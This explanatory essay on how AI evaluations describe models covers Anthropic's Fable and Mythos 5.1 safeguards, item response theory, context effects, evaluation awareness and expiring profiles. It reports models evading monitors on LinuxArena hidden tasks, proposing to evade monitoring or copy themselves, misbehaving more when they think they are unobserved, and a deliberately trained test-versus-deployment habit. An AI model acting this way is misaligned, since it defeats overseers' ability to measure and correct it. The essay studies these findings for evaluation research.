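Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, policies for handling catastrophic risks that also start with capabilities. According to McDermid and colleagues, an early version of Google DeepMind's framework defines its critical levels as those at which a model may pose heightened risk "without additional mitigation". Such a threshold concerns what might happen if the company took no extra precautions, even though it may intend to take them.

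If a model reaches the threshold, the company decides whether its precautions are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, divides these precautions into model-level and system-level measures. Training a model to refuse requests changes its weights, while filters and user monitoring do not. The company's final decision is therefore about a particular release, with particular safeguards and users. Because the two steps are separate, evaluators can test a model before anybody has decided how to sell it, but a headline that a model "crossed a dangerous threshold" describes only the result of that test.

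Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by what a model can do. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has *CB-2* capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Neither definition mentions filters or who has access. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it is not certain that the model does. The company then lists its protections, including classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the weights, and concludes that the remaining risk of catastrophe is low but not negligible.

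### One set of weights, two names

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has stricter safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) says only approved organisations in the United States could use it at first. Anthropic had made the same arrangement for their predecessors in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

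Fable checks for dangerous cyber requests in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations during every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. These safeguards use Fable's internal activations, although they are not part of its weights.

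These safeguards explain an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's account. Anthropic says in its summary that both Fable and Mythos have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released. It later says that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the safeguards were triggered in all the cyber tests. Both claims are correct, since the first is about the weights and the second is about what Fable's users normally get. The table separates these two kinds of claim.

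| Claim | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights have the strongest cyber capabilities Anthropic had released | Yes | Yes |
| Its weights may be able to help significantly with known chemical or biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Its weights cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Yes | Yes |
| Its weights cannot fully replace Anthropic's own researchers | Yes | Yes |
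| Approved users can get its full cyber capabilities | No | Yes |
| It gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 | Yes | No |
| Anyone can use it | Yes | No |

Findings about what Mythos cannot do generally carry over to Fable, because the safeguards only block the model or hand its work to a weaker one, Opus 4.8. If the weights that Mythos and Fable share cannot replace a rare weapons expert, adding a filter will not change that. Findings about what Fable does not do may not apply to Mythos, since the safeguards may be the only thing preventing the behaviour. Tendencies are harder to carry over in either direction. Fable should share Mythos's tendency to accept claims of authorisation when the shared weights produce the answer, but not when Opus 4.8 does.

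Some of the evidence about these weights comes from an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used that version in some of the biology tests because refusals lowered the scores. This is a reasonable way to find out how dangerous the model could be, since retraining might remove the refusals anyway, but it would be a poor way to predict how either product usually behaves.

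The arrangement also provides evidence about the 2024 argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expected models to be somewhat useful for the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but said the information was already on the internet. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in related fields. They were judging plans, not laboratory results, and the trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. Still, the model seems to offer more than a web search, so the case for restriction is stronger than it was in 2024.

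Narayanan and Kapoor were right that restrictions would also block harmless uses. Anthropic says that Fable's cyber classifiers will block some harmless requests because it chose a wide safety margin. It partly addresses this by checking who users are, as Wybitul proposes, and letting approved biologists use Mythos. Business customers can also use the Mythos weights through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities. Claude Security limits the task instead of the user, so it is a third deployment of the same weights, with its own risks.

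Some of Anthropic's claims about what the model can do also depend on what surrounds it. One test, LinuxArena, measures how often a model completes a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing. Against an Opus 4.8 monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning turned off and 13.9% with it on. The earlier Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both conditions, against a monitor based on the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was when it came out. But this compares each model with the monitor of its time, and a different monitor could make Mythos 5.1 look more or less stealthy.

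A risk rating can change while the model and its deployment stay the same, because the rating also depends on how confident the developer is in its assessment. After disclosures in 2026 about how AI models had behaved in misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but it had become less certain.

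Fable's safeguards also show that "outside the model" can mean very different places. An email scanner runs on the recipient's side and works whichever model wrote the message. Fable's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic controls, and protect people only as long as everyone has to use the model through those servers. If someone stole the weights, or Anthropic published them, anyone could run the model without the classifiers, and there would no longer be any difference between Fable and Mythos. The email scanner would still work.

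## When a relational description stops being informative

Claude Fable 5.1's results on cyber tests mattered to its customers, but they showed almost nothing about what its weights could do, because its safeguards intervened every time. In the same way, any relational description can be true of a system without helping anyone distinguish it from other systems or predict what it will do next.

A relational description stops being informative when the test is far too easy or too hard, when the context determines what every model does, or when a model can recognise the test. It also stops being informative when it is vague enough to fit anything, or when the system has changed since the test.

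### Too easy or too hard

A test that every model passes cannot show which model is best. Item response theory measures how much each question helps. In the two-parameter model, a question with discrimination $a$, which the test taker has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, provides this much information about the test taker's level $\theta$:

$$I = a^2\,p(1-p).$$

The formula compares a signal with noise. The signal is the rate at which the chance of a correct answer rises with $\theta$, which is $a\,p(1-p)$. The noise is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, which is $p(1-p)$. Dividing the square of the signal by the noise gives $I$.

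The standard error of the estimated level is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For $a=1$, the table shows about how many questions a tester needs to reduce the standard error to 0.2.

| Level minus difficulty | Chance of success (%) | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 0.105 | 238 |
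| 4 | 98.2 | 0.018 | 1,415 |

Questions that are four units too hard are just as unhelpful, since $p(1-p)$ is the same for 1.8% as for 98.2%.

Two models whose levels are one unit apart would differ by 23 percentage points on questions at the weaker model's level, but by only 1.1 points on questions four units below it. On those easier questions, mistakes in the test can affect scores more than the difference between the models does. If the answer key is wrong for two questions out of 100, a model that answers every question correctly will score 98%, and a model that scores 99% must have matched at least one wrong answer.

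Tests for rare misbehaviour have the same problem at the other end of the scale. Suppose one model does something forbidden in 1 conversation out of 1,000 and another in 1 out of 100,000. In 100 test conversations, the first model will score zero 90% of the time and the second almost always will, so the test will usually not distinguish them. Over ten million real conversations, the first would cause about 10,000 incidents and the second about 100.

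A tester should suspect this problem when scores bunch near 0% or 100%, or when two runs of one model differ as much as two models do. For a capability test, testers can choose questions close to the model's level, but writing and answering such questions gets harder as models approach the level of the best experts. For rare misbehaviour, testers can put models under more pressure, as PropensityBench does, but the results are then a worse guide to ordinary use. An easy test is still useful after an update, because a model that fails it probably has something wrong with it.

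### When the context explains everything

Scores can also vary widely across test conditions without differing between models. Suppose a tester measures how often two models break a rule, first with no time pressure and then with a tight deadline. Here are three invented sets of results, in percent.

| Case | Model A, no pressure | Model A, deadline | Model B, no pressure | Model B, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
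| 1 | 10 | 12 | 60 | 62 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 60 |

To see where the variation comes from, write the rate for model $m$ in context $c$ as

$$y_{mc} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + \gamma_{mc}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all four rates, $\alpha_m$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and $\beta_c$ is the context's average minus $\mu$. The *interaction* $\gamma_{mc}$ is what remains of each rate after subtracting these three terms. The total variance is the sum of the average squares of $\alpha_m$, $\beta_c$ and $\gamma_{mc}$.

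In case 1, $\mu$ is 36. The model moves the rate by 25 points either way, and the context moves it by 1. The model therefore accounts for 625/626 of the variance, or 99.8%. One test in either context would tell the models apart.

In case 2, both models average 35% and both contexts average 35%, so all the variance comes from the interaction between model and context. Like the two children who were equally aggressive on average, these models differ only in their profiles across contexts.

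In case 3, the context accounts for everything. The profile is useful for predicting what either model will do under a deadline, but not for telling the two models apart.

Real results can come close to case 3. Hoscilowicz tested versions of Qwen3 on 76 scenarios about topics such as shutdown and monitoring, adding one of two short endings to each prompt. One ending told the model to put finishing the task first and protect its ability to act, while the other told it to be transparent and obey human overrides. An AI judge counted how often the models proposed or endorsed strategies such as evading monitoring or copying themselves. These are the rates, in percent, for two sizes of the version trained to follow instructions.

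| Model | Ending that favours the task | Ending that demands obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 |

The ending accounts for 99.1% of the variance in Hoscilowicz's rates, the model for 0.3% and the interaction between them for 0.6%. He does not report this breakdown, but it follows from the rates. The two low rates are consistent with three and two responses out of 71, so the models may differ there by a single response.

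Hoscilowicz also tested reasoning versions of both sizes, and raw versions not trained to follow instructions. Across all six models, the ending still accounts for about 93% of the variance, and most of the rest comes from the interaction between ending and model. Switching endings lowered the rate by 42 and 35 points for the two raw models, but by 68 to 79 points for the other four. The profile is therefore hardly any use for identifying a model's size, but it helps separate raw models from trained ones.

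The balance is different in PropensityBench, where the same split across the six models and three conditions tabulated earlier gives 39% for the model, 48% for the context and 13% for the interaction. This is probably because Hoscilowicz's endings were instructions on how to behave, and models that follow instructions well will behave alike when the instructions leave little to decide. PropensityBench's messages only made a forbidden tool more tempting.

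These percentages depend on which endings and models are tested. Milder endings would reduce the share for context, and adding a very different model would increase the share for the model. Models can also have tendencies of their own even when context has a large share. If every glass in a batch breaks under a hammer and none breaks under a feather, force explains all the variation even though every glass is fragile.

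When swapping prompts changes a lot and swapping models changes almost nothing, testers can look for contexts between the extremes. If a prompt has no special ending, or contains two conflicting instructions, the response depends more on the model. Even then, two models that match in every context tested so far may differ in the next, just as 6 and 12 in the earlier example are both divisible by 1, 2 and 3, but only 12 is divisible by 4.

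### Tests that a model can recognise

A model with *evaluation awareness* can tell that somebody is testing it. This matters only if the model also behaves differently as a result. Let $r_t$ be how often the model misbehaves when it takes its situation for a test, and $r_d$ how often it does so when it takes its situation for real use. Let $q_t$ be the probability that it takes a test for a test, and $q_d$ the probability that it takes real use for a test. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the rates of misbehaviour are

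$$\text{in tests: } q_t r_t + (1-q_t)\,r_d, \qquad \text{in use: } q_d r_t + (1-q_d)\,r_d,$$

and the rate in use exceeds the rate in tests by

$$(q_t - q_d)(r_d - r_t).$$

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, mistakes 10% of real use for a test, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% otherwise. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8%, but users will experience 9.1%. The two rates would be equal if the model suspected a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion made no difference to how often it misbehaved. For example, a model that always suspected a test would be as cautious in deployment as in tests, for as long as it stayed suspicious.

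In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues studied whether models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets, and scored each model by how often it rated a test as more test-like than a piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, below a human baseline of 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work.

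A model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it otherwise. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 13% of the transcripts from an automated auditor included an unprompted remark by the model that it might be in a test. This figure probably underestimates $q_t$, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Both results concern models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the stronger models of 2026 can recognise.

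Studying the second bracket requires changing what the model takes its situation to be. Anthropic found directions in Sonnet 4.5's activations that separated artificial scenarios from realistic ones, suppressed them and reran the tests. Suppressing some of these directions made misaligned behaviour more common, which suggests that awareness of the test had been preventing some of it. But steering could also have caused the increase by damaging the model in other ways, so testers need to compare the result with the effect of random directions of similar strength.

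In 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues tried the method on a model they had trained to add type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data each variable holds) more often in tests than in deployment. They steered it with a direction taken from the model before this training. The steered model wrote code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. This is encouraging because developers could prepare such a direction before a model learns to treat tests differently. However, the researchers trained this habit deliberately, and one that arises naturally may be harder to change by steering.

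Developers can also make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on tasks that people have given to a model. To check whether a model recognises a test, they can change only the details that make the scenario look artificial and see whether its behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may still be responding to details they didn't think to change. Monitoring real use avoids artificial scenarios, but it finds misbehaviour only after it has happened, and a model might also recognise monitoring.

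If testers cannot say how the model distinguishes their tests from deployment, they face the worst case that Bellot and colleagues considered, in which something unspecified has changed and past behaviour does not rule out any decision.

### An average over every environment

A description can also fail because it leaves so much open that almost any system could satisfy it. The mathematics is clearest for a proposal that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they place no restriction on how the agent works inside. An agent $A$ has the score

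$$\Upsilon(A) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(A,\mu).$$

The sum covers every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. $V(A,\mu)$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

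This is an ordinary test score whose weights follow a fixed rule favouring simple environments. On this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a crude program that just records which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

No program can calculate $K$ exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the score's definition as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises the score for giving the simplest problems a very high weight.

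A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Formally, $K$ depends on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translator program, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to $K$. Legg and Hutter did not expect this to matter much, because they expected translators between reasonable machines to be short, but $K$ is an exponent in the formula, so a translator of only 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

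*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how strongly an agent's score can depend on the reference machine used for scoring. AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score when its own reference machine is also the one used for scoring. If AIXI's first action is to go left, there is another reference machine that gives 99% of the weight to an environment where agents that start by going left never get any reward and all other agents get the maximum. When that machine is used for scoring, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

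The same trick can give poor agents high scores. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, we can choose a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as we like. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally until an agent departs from the favoured behaviour, and then gives no reward from that point on.

If rewards count only for a limited number of steps, some machines even give all agents the same score. Such a machine pairs each environment with equally weighted copies in which the effects of the actions are swapped. For example, with one step and two actions, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0 in one copy, and the reverse holds in the other. Both actions then have an average reward of one half. Scores on a test with these weights therefore give no information about any agent, however many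 environments the test includes.

Leike and Hutter prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards the first one's choice and punishes the second's. A wider range of environments makes a test fairer up to a point, but if the range includes every computable environment, we can't rank agents without weighting the environments.

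The best reply is that these machines are absurd. Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, and note that the machine that treats all agents equally has no short programs. But they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A definition could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard machine.

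Evaluators of real systems have an easier task because they do not need a score for all purposes. A hospital can weight contexts by how often they occur in its wards, and it should choose those weights before seeing how the candidate systems perform. The resulting score describes how well a system suits that hospital. Publishing the results for each context separately lets other hospitals apply their own weights.

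### Rocks, thermostats and frames

Abel and colleagues find the same kind of freedom in describing something as an agent, since somebody has to choose the frame of reference. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. They also point out that we can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

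Some frames help us predict a system's behaviour better than others. If all frames were equally good, calling a system an agent would be uninformative, because everything would be an agent in some frame. If we describe a working thermostat as trying to keep a room at the temperature on its dial, we can predict that it will turn the heating on when somebody opens a window in January, turn it off when the room fills with people, and respond when somebody turns the dial to 23 degrees. This short description covers all three cases, and a failed prediction in any of them could show that it was wrong.

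The rock's supposed goal of rolling downhill predicts nothing that gravity does not already predict. Its supposed goal of convincing us that it is a rock fits anything it could do. The broken thermostat, which always sets the room to 20 degrees, falls between these cases. Calling that its goal gives correct predictions, but so does the plainer description "its setting never changes".

Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible principle for choosing frames, an idea they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They do not adopt it, and say it is unclear which principles are defensible. It seems to be a good principle for AI evaluation, where people usually ascribe goals to predict behaviour, but it will not always pick out one frame. A heating engineer and a physicist want different predictions about the same thermostat, so they may reasonably draw its boundary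 in different places.

Calling the choice of frame "arbitrary" can wrongly suggest that the answer within a frame is arbitrary too. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it against the road or another car, but once we have chosen, the answer is a fact about how the car is moving. Similarly, once we have chosen a frame, whether a thermostat counts as an agent in that frame is no longer up to us. However, physicists have exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has comparable rules for agency.

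Someone who says that a model "wants" to avoid shutdown should therefore be able to name a result that would count against the claim. If resisting shutdown counts as evidence for the claim, and accepting shutdown counts as evidence that the model is biding its time, the description is as uninformative as the rock's. The claim regains some content if its supporter states in advance when the model will resist and when it will not.

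### Any four objects can form a ring

The mathematician Max Newman identified an extreme case of an uninformative description. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts, and nothing about the parts or relations themselves. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that a claim about pure structure tells us almost nothing except how many objects there are.

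Two systems have the same structure if we can match their objects one to one so that related objects in one system correspond to related objects in the other. Newman uses the example of a group of people. Suppose Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Carl, Carl knows Dora and Dora knows Ann, and no other pair know each other. We can draw the group as four dots in a ring, with a line between each pair who know each other. This diagram is informative because four people might easily have been acquainted in a different pattern.

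If we remove the word "knows", the claim becomes "some relation connects these four people in a ring". This is true of any four people, even strangers, and of any four spoons. We can put the spoons in any order and define a relation that holds between each spoon and the next, and between the last and the first. The claim would be false only if there were not four objects.

Russell might have replied that his claim covers only real relations, not ones we invent by listing pairs. Newman shows that this restriction does not help. Suppose a pattern connects the first of four events to each of the other three. If we name the first event with a Roman letter and the rest with Greek letters, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces exactly this pattern. It is a real relation, though an unimportant one. Restricting the claim to important relations does not work either, because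 we would have to judge how important relations are while knowing only their pattern.

Newman's remedy is to specify at least one relation that we understand directly, such as causal proximity, which is roughly the relation between events that are next to each other in space, time or cause. The claim that this particular relation has a certain structure could easily be false. But he sees that the remedy creates a problem for Russell, since anyone who allows direct knowledge of one relation has to explain why we could not know others in the same way.

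Philosophers still disagree about how much of Russell's position survives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended the objection to scientific theories in 1985. If we replace every term for something unobservable with "some property or relation", the theory's only remaining content is its observable predictions and how many objects exist. Defenders have suggested keeping terms such as "extended" that apply to both observable and unobservable things, or allowing only natural or causally significant relations. Demopoulos replied that keeping those terms does not add the missing content, and that a theory's significant claims can be about relations that are not natural.

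Behavioural profiles mostly escape Newman's objection because they specify the relations they describe. "Answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34" gives both the input and the output, and could be false. Claims about what a network represents are more vulnerable. Suppose a researcher says that a model contains a map of Europe because there is some way to translate its activations for the names of 50 cities into the cities' positions. If any translation is allowed, a list that pairs each activation with the right position counts as one. The researcher would then have shown only that the model has a different activation for each city.

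To avoid this, researchers can choose a simple kind of probe in advance and check it on cities they did not use to train it. A random list would fail this check. For a stronger test, they can change the activation for one city and see whether the model's answers about distances change to match. This follows Newman's advice, since it replaces "some relation" with a specific causal one. The test cannot establish that the researcher's map is the only good description of those activations, but it could have failed, and no one could have predicted its result from a list made to fit the 50 cities.

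### Profiles that expire

Even a good profile describes a system at a particular time. A developer may change the weights and keep the product's name, an agent may collect notes about its users, and some systems keep learning while in use. The old profile may then describe only an earlier version of the system.

Whether a relational description has stopped being informative depends partly on what counts as context. Legg and Hutter treat an agent as a rule that determines each action from the entire history of observations, rewards and actions. On this definition, learning does not change the agent, because the rule already specifies what the agent will do after every possible history. Similarly, Abel and colleagues point out that we can call the same system adaptive because it acts differently in different situations, or fixed because it always acts the same way in the same situation.

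If an agent has frozen weights and its memory counts as part of the context, its complete behavioural profile stays accurate however long it runs. But no tester has the complete profile. Testers usually start with an empty memory, and after six months of work the agent is in contexts that nobody tested. The same profile may show that the agent rarely skips a safety check when its memory is empty, but often does once its notes record that users complained about delays.

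Learning can also reverse a comparison between systems. *Universal Intelligence* describes one agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. Another averages 0.2 while it explores for the first 80 rounds, then earns 1.0 in every round after that.

| Rounds | Total for the quick agent | Total for the exploring agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 36 |
| 640 | 576 | 576 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 936 |

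A 100-round test would make the quick agent look much better, although the exploring agent is the better choice for any job longer than 640 rounds. Repeating the short test would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Testing for as long as the job will last would avoid this error, but may be impractical if the job lasts for years.

An update to the weights replaces the whole function from contexts to behaviour, so old test results are evidence only to the extent that the new model resembles the old one. Even small updates can have wide effects. For example, training GPT-4o on bad advice about cars led it to recommend bank robbery. Retesting only the skills an update was meant to change would miss some of the most worrying changes.

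Developers can rerun a fixed set of prompts after every change. Suppose a model's rate of misbehaviour on such prompts rises from 1% to 5%. With 100 independent prompts, an alarm that goes off at four or more failures would miss this increase about 26% of the time. If the rate had stayed at 1%, the alarm would still go off about 2% of the time. A larger set would do better, but if developers also use those prompts in training, the model may improve only on them.

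A useful profile should therefore record the exact version of the weights, the state of any memory and the date of the test. Users of a hosted model often cannot check the version themselves. If the provider does not announce updates, the only sign of one may be a change in the answers to familiar prompts, which users will see only if they kept the old answers.
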